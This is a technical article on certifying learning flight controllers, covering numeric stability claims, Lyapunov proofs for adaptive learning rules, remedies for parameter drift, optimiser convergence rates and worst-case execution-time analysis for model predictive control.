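US airworthiness rules define stability by behavior that engineers can demonstrate in flight. Wilkinson and colleagues cite rules that require a transport aircraft to return to within a set percentage of its trimmed speed after a disturbance, and its oscillations to die out. A stability claim about a learner should likewise give numbers in degrees and seconds.

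The stability claim should first define the system boundary, which has to include the optimiser's internal memory. Many optimisers keep a running sum of past gradients, called momentum. If each update keeps 90% of the previous sum, a parameter keeps moving after its gradients fall to zero, by a total of nine times its last step. Two aircraft with the same motion and parameters but different momentum can therefore behave differently in the next second. The claim should also bound the parameters, because good tracking does not guarantee that they stay bounded.

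The claim then needs to state the operating conditions, the largest disturbance, the allowed overshoot, the recovery time and the maximum rate at which parameters may change. The example claim below is for the pitch controller above, but the correction strength k is now the elevator's effectiveness b, which varies with airspeed, multiplied by a learned gain g.

| Element | Claim |
|---|---|
| System boundary | Pitch motion, learned gain, optimiser memory, and a limiter between the optimiser and the controller |
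| Operating conditions | b between 2 and 4, changing by at most 0.005 per second |
| Learned gain | g between 2 and 9, changing by at most 0.02 per second |
| Disturbance | Gusts that accelerate the pitch by at most 1 degree per second squared |
| Starting upset | At most 3 degrees |
| Allowed overshoot | At most 8 degrees |
| Recovery | Within 1.5 degrees after 8 seconds, and from then on |

The upset, overshoot and recovery limits apply to the size √(e² + (e′/3)²), which counts a pitch rate of 3 degrees per second as equal to a pitch error of 1 degree. The pitch error alone never exceeds this size.

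The proof begins with fixed settings. The limits on b and g keep k between 4 and 36. Without gusts, the quantity (e′ + e)² + (k − 1)·e² shrinks exactly as e^(−2t) for any fixed k in this range. Converting it back to the size defined above costs a factor of at most 2.05, so

‖x(t)‖ ≤ 2.05·e^(−t)·‖x₀‖

Shamma and Athans's theorem extends this to changing settings. If every fixed setting satisfies a bound with overshoot factor m and decay rate λ, the changing system keeps the same m and a slower decay rate η, provided that the matrix of coefficients in its equations never changes faster than

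(λ − η)² / (4·m·ln m)

With λ = 1, η = 0.5 and m = 2.05, this limit is 0.0425 per second. The scaled equations contain k/3, so k may change by up to 0.127 per second. The elevator's effectiveness uses up to 9 × 0.005 = 0.045 of that allowance and the learner up to 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, for a total of 0.125. The limiter must move the gain smoothly between updates, because the theorem does not allow jumps.

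Gusts add a response that fades at the same rate. Summed over time, these responses contribute at most 2.05/(0.5 × 3) ≈ 1.37 degrees for each unit of gust acceleration. The result is an input-to-state stability bound with numbers:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ 2.05·e^(−0.5t)·‖x₀‖ + 1.37·max ‖w‖

For a starting upset of 3 degrees and gusts of up to 1 degree per second squared, the deviation never exceeds 7.52 degrees. After 8 seconds, it is at most 1.48 degrees.

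This proof doesn't depend on the learning rule, because the limiter enforces the gain's range and rate whatever the optimiser computes. But at 0.02 per second, the gain needs almost six minutes to cross its range. That may be fast enough to follow fuel burn, but it is far too slow after sudden damage, which was the best reason for learning in operation. Shamma and Athans acknowledge that their condition can be stricter than necessary, so a different proof might permit faster learning. The proof for this bound also assumes immediate control action, so an applicant would have to check the effect of delay separately.

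The controller could also meet this claim and still fail an airworthiness rule. Section 25.181 of the US rules requires heavy damping of short pitch oscillations, which Wilkinson and colleagues interpret as shrinking to a negligible level within one cycle. With k fixed at 36, the stability claim is true, but about 35% of the oscillation remains after one cycle, so the design needs more damping.

### Two faulty claims

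A controller can keep all signals bounded and bring the pitch error to zero, yet still be unsafe to fly. For example, if the pitch error x obeys x′ = 2x − g·x and the learner raises the gain g at the rate g′ = 0.01·x², then x² + (g − 2)²/0.01 stays constant. Both the error and the gain therefore remain bounded, and the gain keeps rising until the error has vanished. But if the error starts at 1 degree and the gain at 0, the constant is 401. When the gain reaches 2, after about 1.8 seconds, the second term is zero, so x² is 401 and the error is about 20 degrees.

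According to *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, transients of this kind, including large errors and violent control signals, greatly restricted the use of adaptive controllers. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 4 would reduce the peak in this example to 1.4 degrees. However, Jacklin warns that fast adaptation often causes high-frequency oscillation, especially when measurements are noisy. The claim needs a limit on the peak and a recovery time so that a certifier can judge this trade-off.

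**"The parameters converge to their true values, provided that the response from parameter error to output error is strictly positive real."** Strictly positive real means, roughly, that the output error stays less than 90 degrees out of phase with the parameter-driven signal at every frequency. Shen and colleagues note that complex adaptive systems often violate this condition. *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* similarly states that most plants violate the standard assumptions of adaptive control, even in fairly benign conditions. To check the condition in service, an operator would need the aircraft's current response at all frequencies, including wing vibration and actuator lag, which no routine flight measurement provides.

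Many convergence proofs also assume persistent excitation, the condition that incoming data vary enough to determine all the parameters. A flight computer can check this condition only on data it has already received. Good control also tends to reduce this variation. Jacklin explains that once the control error is close to zero, the learner receives little useful information and may start fitting measurement noise. Adding a test signal restores the information but makes the control less accurate.

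An applicant can repair such a claim by replacing hidden conditions with ones that instruments can monitor. In the pitch example, the limiter enforces the gain's range and rate, and accelerometers give evidence about gusts. Airspeed indicates the elevator's effectiveness, but only if the elevator is undamaged and free of ice. The claim must also state that condition and how the crew or a monitor would detect that it no longer holds.

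## Proving that the learning rule keeps its parameters bounded

The limiter in the last section made the pitch controller's stability easy to prove, but it also made the controller learn very slowly. To allow faster learning, an applicant has to prove properties of the learning rule itself, starting with the boundedness of its parameters. Control engineers prove such properties with a Lyapunov function, which here measures how far the parameters are from their correct values.

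### A Lyapunov proof for streaming regression

Gibson and Acharya give the proof for streaming regression. At each step, the learner receives a vector of measurements xₜ, called features, and predicts an output θₜ·xₜ, where θₜ is its current estimate of the parameters. It then receives the true output, θ*·xₜ, where θ* is fixed but unknown. For an aircraft, the features could be the elevator angle and the pitch rate, and the output could be the pitch acceleration.

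Write δₜ = θₜ − θ* for the parameter error. The prediction error is then eₜ = δₜ·xₜ, and online gradient descent on the loss ½eₜ² gives the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ·eₜ·xₜ, with ηₜ = α/(m + |xₜ|²)

where α lies between 0 and 2 and m is positive. Engineers call this step size "normalised" because it shrinks when the features are large. The constant m prevents division by zero.

The Lyapunov function is the squared parameter error, V = |δ|². Subtracting θ* from both sides of the update and squaring gives

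Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ − 2ηₜeₜ(δₜ·xₜ) + ηₜ²eₜ²|xₜ|²

Since δₜ·xₜ is the prediction error eₜ, the change in V is

Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ = −ηₜ·eₜ²·(2 − ηₜ|xₜ|²)

Normalisation makes ηₜ|xₜ|² smaller than α, so the bracket is larger than 2 − α, which is positive. V therefore never grows, and the parameters stay bounded without projection.

The same equation limits the prediction errors. V starts at V₁ and cannot fall below zero, so all its decreases together add up to at most V₁. If no feature vector is ever longer than X, this gives

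Σ eₜ² ≤ (m + X²)·V₁ / (α(2 − α))

A sum of squares can stay finite over an endless run only if the terms go to zero, so the prediction error vanishes.

For a single feature that always equals 3, with m = 1 and α = 1, the step size is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and each update multiplies the parameter error by 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.1. If the parameter error starts at 2, the prediction errors are 6, 0.6, 0.06 and so on. Their squares add up to 36.4, within the bound of 40.

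With a fixed step of 0.3, the factor would be 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −1.7. The parameter error would change sign at every update and grow about 200-fold in ten updates. The same step works well when the feature is 1, where the factor is 0.7, and it remains stable up to a feature of about 2.58. An engineer who tested it only on features below 2.5 would not see the instability.

The proof does not show that the learner finds θ*. Suppose there are two features, both always equal to 1, and the true parameters are 2 and 1. The data determine only the sum of the parameters. A learner that starts at (0, 0) ends up at (1.5, 1.5) and predicts perfectly. If the features later change to 1 and −1, the true output is 1 but the learner predicts 0. Like a regret bound, the bound on the total squared error allows this error to occur hours into a flight.

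### Steps that vanish and steps that keep adapting

Step sizes in regret theory usually shrink over time, typically as 1/√t or 1/t. Gibson and Acharya attribute the difference between these step sizes and those in the Lyapunov proof to what each proof has to bound. The regret proof allows adversarial losses, for which there may be no correct parameter, and it has to keep the sum of the step sizes small. The Lyapunov proof assumes that a correct parameter exists and only requires each step to be small relative to the current features.

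The choice of step size matters most after a sudden change. Suppose a learner has made a million updates when damage shifts the true parameter by 2. With the feature at 3, the prediction error jumps to 6. The normalised rule reduces it to 0.6 in one update. A step size of 0.3/√t has shrunk to 0.0003 by then, so the same reduction takes about 850 updates, or 8.5 seconds at 100 updates per second.

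A learner whose steps do not shrink can keep adapting, but it also keeps responding to noise. In this example, a measurement error of 0.1 moves the normalised learner's estimate by 0.03 at every update, however long the system has run. Shrinking the steps over time averages such errors out.

### How a small disturbance makes the parameters drift

The proof above assumes perfect measurements. If a constant disturbance d is added to the true output, for example by a biased sensor, the prediction error becomes eₜ = δₜxₜ − d, and the learner can bring it to zero only by making the parameter wrong by d/x.

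Let d be 0.1 and suppose the feature is only 0.01, because the aircraft is flying straight and the controls hardly move. The learner starts with the correct parameter. Each update adds at most 0.001 to the parameter error, which approaches 0.1/0.01 = 10. The error reaches 6.3 after 10,000 updates, 9.5 after 30,000 and 9.9 after 50,000. At 100 updates per second, 50,000 updates take a little over eight minutes.

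When the pilot starts to manoeuvre and the feature returns to 3, the prediction error jumps to about 30. Control engineers call the slow movement "parameter drift" and the sudden error a "burst". Drift is hard to notice because the prediction error falls from 0.1 towards zero while the parameter gets worse, so a monitor that tracks only prediction errors would show steady improvement until the burst.

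The learner recovers quickly, cutting the prediction error to about 3 at the next update, but by then a controller that uses the estimate has already acted on it.

### Four remedies and what they cost

The table compares four standard remedies in this example. The true parameter is 2, the learner starts at that value, and the feature stays at 0.01 for 50,000 updates before returning to 3.

| Remedy | What the engineer must know beforehand | Prediction error when the feature returns to 3 |
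|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 30 |
| Projection onto the range −5 to 5 | A range that contains the true parameter | 8.9 |
| Leakage of 0.1% per update | Nothing, if the leakage is constant | 2.8 |
| Dead zone of 0.2 | The largest possible disturbance | 0.1 |
| Persistent excitation: a feature of 3 at every 100th update | A test signal that is safe to apply | 0.3 |

Projection preserves the Lyapunov argument because it never moves the estimate further from a true parameter inside the permitted range. The argument fails if damage moves the true parameter outside that range. Projection also does not prevent drift within the range. Patil (2026) points out in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* that a constraint rules out some parameter values without adding information about the rest.

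Leakage, also called the σ-modification, pulls the estimate a little towards zero at every update. It has the same form as weight decay in machine learning. The drawback is that the learner loses what it has learned. In the example, the estimate falls from the correct value of 2 to about 1.1. If the true parameter were 10, the estimate would fall to 1.8, and the prediction error when the feature returned would be about 25, almost as bad as with no remedy.

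Gibson and Acharya apply leakage, which pulls the estimate toward zero, only when the estimate leaves a known set that contains the true parameter. If that set is a ball around zero, the pull always reduces the parameter error. Far outside the ball, the pull outweighs the effect of any bounded disturbance, so all signals stay bounded. Restricting leakage this way avoids forgetting inside the ball, but the engineer must again know the size of the true parameter.

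Constant leakage can itself cause bursts when it acts on a feedback gain. Take the unstable plant x′ = 2x − g·x from the last section, with the learning rule g′ = x² − 0.01·g. If the error x starts at 1 degree and the gain g at 0, the gain rises to about 4.2 and the error almost disappears. The gain then leaks away, and after about 75 seconds it falls below 2, the value needed for stability. At about three minutes, the error bursts to roughly 1.2 degrees without any disturbance. Gusts would start this growth earlier, when the gain had leaked less, and so make the burst smaller. One variant, the e-modification, multiplies the leakage by the size of the error, so the leakage fades as the error does.

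A dead zone switches learning off whenever the prediction error is small enough for the disturbance to explain it. For the normalised rule with α = 1, a dead zone of twice the largest disturbance is sufficient, because V then falls at every update. However, the learner stops improving inside the dead zone, even if the disturbance disappears. If the engineer allows for disturbances of up to 1 and sets the dead zone to 2, prediction errors of nearly 2 can persist indefinitely.

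Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, compare projection with dead zones for a nonlinear plant with one state and one unknown parameter. They measure performance by the sum of the largest state, the largest control signal and the fastest change in the control signal, in the worst case over all permitted parameters and disturbances. With projection, this worst-case sum grows without limit as the assumed parameter range widens. With a dead zone, it grows without limit as the assumed disturbance bound increases, provided that the parameter is uncertain enough. A dead zone is therefore the better choice when the disturbances are well known but the parameter range is a guess, and projection is better in the opposite case.

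Persistent excitation differs in that it supplies information, provided that the features vary enough in every time window of some fixed length. In the example, a feature of 3 at every 100th update corrects the estimate before it can drift by more than about 0.14. However, the test signals used to vary the features make control less accurate.

Low regret also conflicts with persistent excitation. Gibson and Acharya describe a common design that adds random test signals to the control input and shrinks their variance as 1/√t, because they would otherwise add too much regret. After a million updates, the signals' standard deviation is about 3% of its original value.

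Concurrent learning reduces the need for tests by storing informative data and replaying them during quiet periods. Patil describes this as retaining information the learner acquired earlier. The features need to vary enough only while the learner fills its memory. However, if damage changes the plant, the stored data describe the plant as it was before and pull the estimate towards outdated values.

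Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, note that projection requires a known bound on the parameter, and that a dead zone alone is known to work only for limited starting errors and disturbances. Their controller combines a dead zone with one adjustable gain and extra damping that strengthens as the gain rises. It requires the direction in which each control input acts, but no bounds on the parameters or disturbances. They prove that the state ends up within a chosen distance of its target and that the gain settles at a finite value.

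That theorem applies only if the disturbances enter the plant where the control input does, so that a perfectly informed controller could cancel them. The gain also can rise but never fall, so one violent gust can leave the controller more aggressive for the rest of the flight. The formula for the largest deviation includes the sizes of the disturbance and of the unknown parameters, so a certifier who wants a limit in degrees still has to bound both.

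### When the features are the plant's own state

In adaptive control, the features are usually the plant's state, so the last step of the regression proof, which assumes the features are bounded, would assume what an applicant needs to prove. Without that bound, the proof shows only that the ratio eₜ²/(m + |xₜ|²) goes to zero. The prediction error could still grow if the state grew faster.

The missing step uses the plant's equation. Take a plant whose next state is

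xₜ₊₁ = θ*·xₜ + uₜ

and a controller that applies uₜ = −θₜ·xₜ to cancel the predicted motion. The next state is then −δₜ·xₜ, which has the same size as the prediction error.

If the state grew without limit, it would repeatedly reach new maximums, and at each one the prediction error would be larger than the state one step earlier. The ratio would then approach or exceed 1 at every later maximum, but by the Lyapunov argument it goes to zero. The state must therefore stay bounded. Gibson and Acharya take their regression proof from a 1980 paper by Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, who used an argument of this kind for more general linear plants. The argument requires the state to grow at most in proportion to the largest prediction error so far.

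This argument proves that a bound exists but does not give its value. If the state starts at 1 and the parameter error at 3, with m = 1 and α = 1, the size of the state over successive steps is 1, 3, 4.5, 0.68 and 0.005. If the state starts at 0.01, it still climbs to about 3.7, because the algorithm learns almost nothing while the state is small. An applicant would need a separate calculation to show that such a peak stays within the structural limit.

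Feedback also makes drift worse, because good control shrinks the state and with it the information that could correct the parameters. One plant that Sanei and French's analysis covers is

x′ = θ·x + u + d

where the controller applies u = −a·x − g·x and the learner raises the gain g at the rate α·x². The gain can settle only if the state goes to zero, but a constant disturbance d pushes the state away from zero whenever the gain is finite. The gain therefore grows forever while the state shrinks.

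In this case, the total gain grows roughly as the cube root of 3αd²t. With α = 100 and d = 1, it is about 100 after an hour and about 200 after eight hours. Control appears to improve throughout this time. If the disturbance reverses direction after an hour, the rate of change of the control signal jumps by about 200 units per second, which a real actuator may be unable to follow. High gains also make the loop more sensitive to unmodelled dynamics.

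Some recent results avoid the problem by assuming a stable loop. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Online Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems without the I.I.D. Condition*, study a learner that identifies a nonlinear plant from a single run under feedback. They prove that its average regret goes to zero without persistent excitation, and that the parameters converge if the information about every parameter grows faster than the logarithm of time, a condition that slowly fading test signals can satisfy. But they assume a fixed control policy under which, apart from noise, the state shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Because the learner's estimates never change the controller, the result cannot show that an aircraft remains stable when its controller is updated from those estimates.

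### Deep networks that learn in operation

A deep network passes its input through several layers of adjustable weights, so its output is no longer a weighted sum of fixed features. Engineers can still reuse the regression proof by approximating the network as linear near its current weights. As Patil explains, the sensitivities of the output to each weight then replace the features, and the approximation error acts as a disturbance.

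A network with two weights and the output w₂·w₁·x shows the difficulty. If the true weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 and the estimates are 1 and 2, the prediction is too low by 4x. The linear approximation accounts for 3x of this, and the remaining x is the disturbance. If both estimates were wrong by 10, the disturbance would be 100x. The disturbance stays bounded only if the weights do, so these proofs usually add projection or leakage from the start.

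The architecture and stability papers by Shen and colleagues, both from November 2026, develop an approach called Online Active Learning. In the architecture paper, one network compresses the sensor data and another reconstructs it. The reconstruction error corrects the weights of both networks. To keep the networks from simply learning to copy their input, one variant reconstructs each sensor's data from a different sensor's, and another reconstructs the current measurement from the previous one and an estimate of the motion in between.

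The architecture paper contains only a short stability argument. The squared prediction error falls if the input and the measurements change negligibly compared with the speed of learning, a condition that is hard to guarantee for a car in traffic.

In the stability paper, Shen and colleagues use a Lyapunov function that adds the squared prediction error to the squared parameter errors of all layers. The terms that couple the layers cancel, and leakage makes the remaining terms negative. They conclude that the prediction error and every parameter error go to zero. Their final theorem assumes the following:

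- Every activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.
- The sensitivity of the output to each layer's weights never vanishes or changes sign anywhere in the operating range.
- The inputs are persistently exciting.

The proof has a gap in its treatment of leakage. The learning rule pulls the weights towards zero, but the equation for the parameter error treats the pull as if it were towards the correct weights. These are the same only if the correct weights are all zero. For example, if a single weight has a correct value of 2, a leakage rate of 0.1 and a learning term that corrects the error at a rate of 0.9, it settles at 1.8. If the data stop being informative, it decays to zero.

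The cancellation of the coupling terms also needs more justification. Shen and colleagues define the prediction error, to a first approximation, as the parameter error multiplied by the sensitivities. Its rate of change should therefore depend on how fast the parameters change, but the matrix equation in the proof makes it depend on the parameter errors themselves. That form is correct for the tracking error of a controlled plant, which has its own dynamics, and there the cancellation is standard. For a network that only predicts its sensor data, the equation would need a separate argument. Despite both problems, a weaker result still holds, which is that the learning rule with leakage keeps the parameter errors bounded in the linear approximation.

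The stated conditions also do not guarantee a unique set of correct weights. In the two-weight network above, if x and both weights are always positive, each layer is strictly increasing and no sensitivity vanishes or changes sign. But the weights 2 and 3 give the same output as 1 and 6, so no amount of data can distinguish the two pairs. Patil notes that such symmetries between weights can prevent excitation in deep networks.

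Even a complete proof would cover only the learning process, not the motion of a vehicle that acts on the predictions. Shen and colleagues state that their results still need experimental validation, and they plan to test, among other things, whether natural sensor data satisfy the excitation condition. The two papers contain a design and a list of conditions for a certifier to check, but no evidence from a working system.

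Other researchers have proved more limited results for deep networks inside a control loop. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) selects one layer of a trained network and adapts only that layer after an actuator fault. The tracking error is then ultimately bounded, meaning it eventually stays below a fixed limit but need not reach zero. The proof assumes that the selected layer has an ideal set of weights. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adapts a deep network controller with random exploration that decays as learning progresses. It proves a similar bound on the tracking and parameter errors, but this bound holds only with a certain probability.

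Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, gives a more detailed example, in which a network learns a plant's equations of motion during operation. The learner stores short segments of past motion, uses the network to predict each segment from its starting point, and corrects the weights when the prediction differs from the measurements. Patil uses a Lyapunov analysis to prove that the parameter error is ultimately bounded for a family of such learning rules with projection and leakage, and gives explicit conditions on the learning gains and segment length.

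Patil tested the method on four simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark. With noisy velocity measurements, it had the lowest median prediction error on three tasks, while the error of a concurrent-learning method that estimates accelerations grew up to eightfold. With clean data, it was best on the pendulum, but on two other tasks its error was up to 1.6 times that of the best alternative that used stored data.

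For the basic version of the learning rule, Patil's bound on the parameter error without excitation is larger than the diameter of the permitted set, so it adds little to what projection already ensures. Patil acknowledges that no learning rule can do better without informative data. Even without excitation, the analysis does limit the average prediction error, to a first approximation. It assumes that the plant's state stays bounded, which a separate stabilising controller ensured in the experiments.

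## Showing that the optimiser converges before its deadline

Many real-time controllers solve an optimisation problem at every step and must finish before the deadline. A proof that the learner's parameters stay bounded does not establish how long this computation takes.

The usual design is model predictive control. The controller uses a model to predict the plant's motion over a short horizon, finds the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first input and repeats at the next step. In a learning controller, the model may change between steps. *FOMTools* (Ranjan, Deza and colleagues, 2026) cites the four-legged robot MIT Cheetah 3, which solves its optimisation problem in under 1 ms, and SpaceX, which used automatically generated solver code for precision rocket landing.

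The optimiser starts from a guess and improves it iteratively. A certifier needs to know how many iterations are enough and how long they can take.

### Gradient descent as a feedback loop

Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, treat the solver itself as a control loop. Take gradient descent with a fixed step size α on a problem with one variable. Let x be the error, meaning the guess minus the solution, and let u be the gradient at the guess. Then

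xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α·uₖ

This is a linear system with state x and input u. The gradient closes the loop by turning the current state into the next input. The linear part is known exactly, but the gradient is usually nonlinear and differs from one problem to the next.

The proof therefore replaces the gradient with an inequality that every permitted gradient satisfies. Suppose the curvature of the cost, the rate at which its slope changes, always lies between m and L, with m above zero. The gradient is zero at the solution, so at an error x it must lie between m·x and L·x. Hence

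(u − m·x)·(L·x − u) ≥ 0

Control engineers call such an inequality an integral quadratic constraint because it is quadratic in the signals x and u, and the original theory integrated such expressions over time. The version above holds at each iteration. Other versions hold only for sums over several iterations, and they give better results for algorithms with momentum.

### The matrix condition

The aim is to show that each iteration multiplies the error by at most ρ, for some ρ below 1. For gradient descent, Lessard and colleagues reduce this to finding a number λ ≥ 0 for which

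```
[ 1 − ρ²    −α ]        [ −2mL     L + m ]
[  −α       α² ]  +  λ· [ L + m     −2   ]   ⪯  0
```

The symbol ⪯ 0 means "negative semidefinite". If M is the combined matrix, with entries M₁₁, M₁₂ and M₂₂, then M₁₁x² + 2M₁₂xu + M₂₂u² is never positive, whatever x and u are. Written out, the condition is

(x − αu)² − ρ²x² + 2λ·(u − m·x)·(L·x − u) ≤ 0

The last term is never negative for a permitted gradient, so the sum of the first two terms is at most zero. Since x − αu is the next error, its square is at most ρ² times the current squared error. The squared error is therefore a Lyapunov function for the solver.

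For example, let m = 1, L = 10 and α = 2/11. With λ = 2/121 and ρ² = 81/121, all four entries of the combined matrix are zero, which can be checked by hand. Each iteration therefore multiplies the error by at most ρ = 9/11 ≈ 0.818. In general, the best fixed step size is 2/(L + m), which gives ρ = (L − m)/(L + m). The same result holds for problems with many variables.

Momentum methods also store the previous guess, so their state vector is longer. The squared error then becomes a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables, with the weights in a matrix P. To search for P and λ at a given ρ, one solves a semidefinite program, which is an optimisation problem whose constraints require matrices to be semidefinite. Repeating the search with smaller and smaller ρ gives the best rate that the method can prove. Lessard and colleagues report that a typical program of this kind takes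 less than 10 ms to solve on a laptop.

### From a rate to a time budget

With curvature between 1 and 10, reducing the error 1,000-fold takes ln(1000)/ln(11/9) ≈ 34.4 iterations, so 35 are enough. If each iteration takes 20 microseconds, the solver needs 0.7 ms. A controller that updates 100 times a second has 10 ms per step, so the solver easily meets the deadline.

With curvature between 1 and 1,000, the rate is 0.998. The same reduction then takes about 3,450 iterations, or 69 ms, so the solver misses its deadline by a wide margin. Large curvature ratios are common when some inputs affect the predicted cost far more than others.

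Nesterov's accelerated method, which uses momentum, converges faster. Its guaranteed rate in this case is about 0.984, and based on the rate alone it would need 430 iterations. However, the error bound for a method with memory also contains a starting factor, the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. Lessard and colleagues found that this ratio grows roughly in proportion to L/m. If the ratio is 1,000, the factor adds about 215 iterations, for a total of 645, or 12.9 ms, which is still too slow. An applicant who reads only the rate would wrongly conclude that the method meets the deadline.

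Momentum can also fail on problems it wasn't tuned for. The heavy-ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous movement to each step, can be tuned to converge very fast when the cost is exactly quadratic. Lessard and colleagues could not certify this tuning for curvature ratios above about 18, then found a counterexample with a ratio of 25. From a starting point of 3.3, the guesses settle into an endless cycle of about 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80 instead of reaching the solution at 0, a failure that tests on quadratic costs would never reveal.

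### When the learner changes the problem

The proof for gradient descent uses only the current gradient, so its convergence rate holds even if the cost function changes at every iteration, provided the solution and the curvature limits stay the same. The corresponding guarantee for Nesterov's method holds only up to a curvature ratio of about 12. If the solution also moves, the solver must make up that distance.

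The curvature limits are harder to maintain when a learner updates the plant model. Suppose an update raises the largest curvature from 10 to 12 while the step size stays at 2/11. In the direction of largest curvature, each iteration now multiplies the error by 1 − 24/11 ≈ −1.18. After 35 iterations, the error has grown by a factor of about 350 instead of shrinking by a factor of 1,000.

Errors in the gradient have a similar effect. Lessard and colleagues found that a relative error of 1% can make gradient descent with step size 2/(L + m) unstable once the curvature ratio exceeds 100. A gradient that is 1% too large has the same effect as 1% more curvature, which is enough to make the steps too long.

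A step size of 1/L is much more tolerant of underestimated curvature. In the example, it would remain stable up to a curvature of 20. The theoretically fastest step size is therefore a poor choice for a learner whose model is uncertain, even though a step size of 1/L needs about twice as many iterations (66 instead of 35 at a curvature ratio of 10, and about 6,900 instead of 3,450 at a ratio of 1,000).

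### What current tools can prove

*The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods* (Upadhyaya, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of proof. The user specifies a class of cost functions, an algorithm and the type of Lyapunov proof to look for, and AutoLyap builds and solves the semidefinite program. It covers methods that use gradients but no second derivatives, including those whose step sizes change between iterations.

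AutoLyap also covers some non-convex functions, including those that become convex when a suitable quadratic term is added and those whose gradient is large whenever their value is far above the minimum. An applicant who trains a deep network would have to show that its loss belongs to such a class over the whole operating range, which is usually the hard part.

Performance estimation searches for the worst function in a class for a fixed number of iterations, k, and often finds the tightest possible bound for that class. But Upadhyaya and colleagues explain that the standard semidefinite program has on the order of k² variables and constraints, and that its result need not hold beyond iteration k. For the 3,450 iterations above, it would have around 12 million variables. A Lyapunov proof avoids this growth because it shows that the same inequality holds at every iteration, though its bound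 may be looser.

Yoon, Suh and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization*. They note that a search over a fixed family of Lyapunov functions can miss the best bound if the family is badly chosen. Their procedure converts a performance-estimation proof into a Lyapunov proof with the same bound, and the user can then check the new proof symbolically. For a certifier, a short proof that a person can check is more useful than a large table of numerical weights.

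Other tools design the algorithm as well as analysing it. *Structure, Analysis, and Synthesis of First-Order Algorithms* (Miller, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) uses matrix conditions to construct algorithms with a certified convergence rate, even when the gradients travel over a network with delays or memory. The total objective must be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below a known positive value, and the problem must have a unique solution. The search may not find the fastest algorithm, but the certificate is valid for the one it finds.

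*A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability* (Li and Daescu, 2026) applies similar matrix conditions to Nesterov's method, but it certifies algorithmic stability (low sensitivity to a single data point) rather than convergence, so it does not provide a time budget.

### Certifying one family of problems

A convergence rate based on curvature alone holds for every cost function with that curvature, but a predictive controller solves a much narrower family of problems. If its model is linear and fixed, the problems share the same matrices and differ only in a few numbers, such as the measured state. The solver can also start from the previous step's solution, a technique called warm starting.

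In *Verification of First-Order Methods for Parametric Quadratic Optimization*, Ranjan and Stellato (2024) use this structure to get tighter bounds. They ask how far the solver can be from convergence after K iterations, over all permitted measurements and starting guesses. Computing this worst case exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), so they compute an upper bound by semidefinite programming.

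*Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park and colleagues, 2024) computes the exact worst case. It writes every iteration as a set of linear constraints, with binary variables to record whether a quantity has reached its limit. In the paper's examples, the worst case was several orders of magnitude smaller than the bound from performance estimation. One reason is that standard performance estimation treats a problem and a rotated copy of it as equivalent, so it cannot use the actual matrices. It also cannot represent many kinds of warm start.

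The method can handle tens of iterations, not thousands. The matrices must be fixed, so a learner that changes the model invalidates the result. The method usually bounds the residual, which measures how much the guess changes between iterations. A slow solver can have a small residual while still far from the solution. With curvature between 1 and 1,000 and a step size of 2/1001, a guess that moves by 0.001 could still be 0.5 from the solution.

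The software package FOMTools builds these worst-case problems automatically from a short description of the algorithm. It can also run the algorithm on random inputs and bound the probability that the algorithm misses its accuracy target. In their experiments, Ranjan and colleagues used worst-case analysis to find behaviour that they had missed by sampling. A probability bound also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs, which may be wrong after a fault.

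### How long an iteration takes

The time budget above assumed 20 microseconds per iteration. On a real processor, an iteration's duration depends on what the processor did just before, because a value in the cache, a small fast memory, arrives much sooner than one in main memory. The worst-case execution time is the longest the program can take over all permitted inputs and starting states of the processor.

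Engineers usually estimate the worst-case execution time by static analysis or by measurement. A static analyser examines the program with a model of the hardware and gives a safe upper limit, which may be far too high. Measurement on the real hardware gives accurate times, but only for the cases tested.

*Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) estimates execution time more simply, by dividing the worst-case number of arithmetic operations by the average number the processor performs per second. Because the speed is an average, the result is not a guaranteed upper bound, even if the operation count is a true worst case. If memory delays halve the speed during one control step, that step takes twice as long as estimated.

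The number of iterations is also uncertain. Many predictive controllers solve a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear limits, such as the maximum deflection of a control surface. An active-set solver starts with a guess about which limits the solution will reach, solves the simplified problem, and adds or removes a limit if the guess was wrong. In theory, the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but it is usually small in practice.

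Cimini and Bemporad published *Exact complexity certification of active-set methods for quadratic programming* in 2017. In *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming*, Arnström and Axehill (2020) compute the exact sequence of guesses for every state of interest. They divide these states into regions in which every state leads to the same sequence. The longest sequence gives the worst-case number of iterations.

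Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023), in *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, convert this into a worst-case execution time. If the solver follows the same sequence of steps throughout a region, and its instructions depend only on that sequence, then every problem in the region takes the same time to solve. Engineers therefore need to time only one problem per region on the actual hardware.

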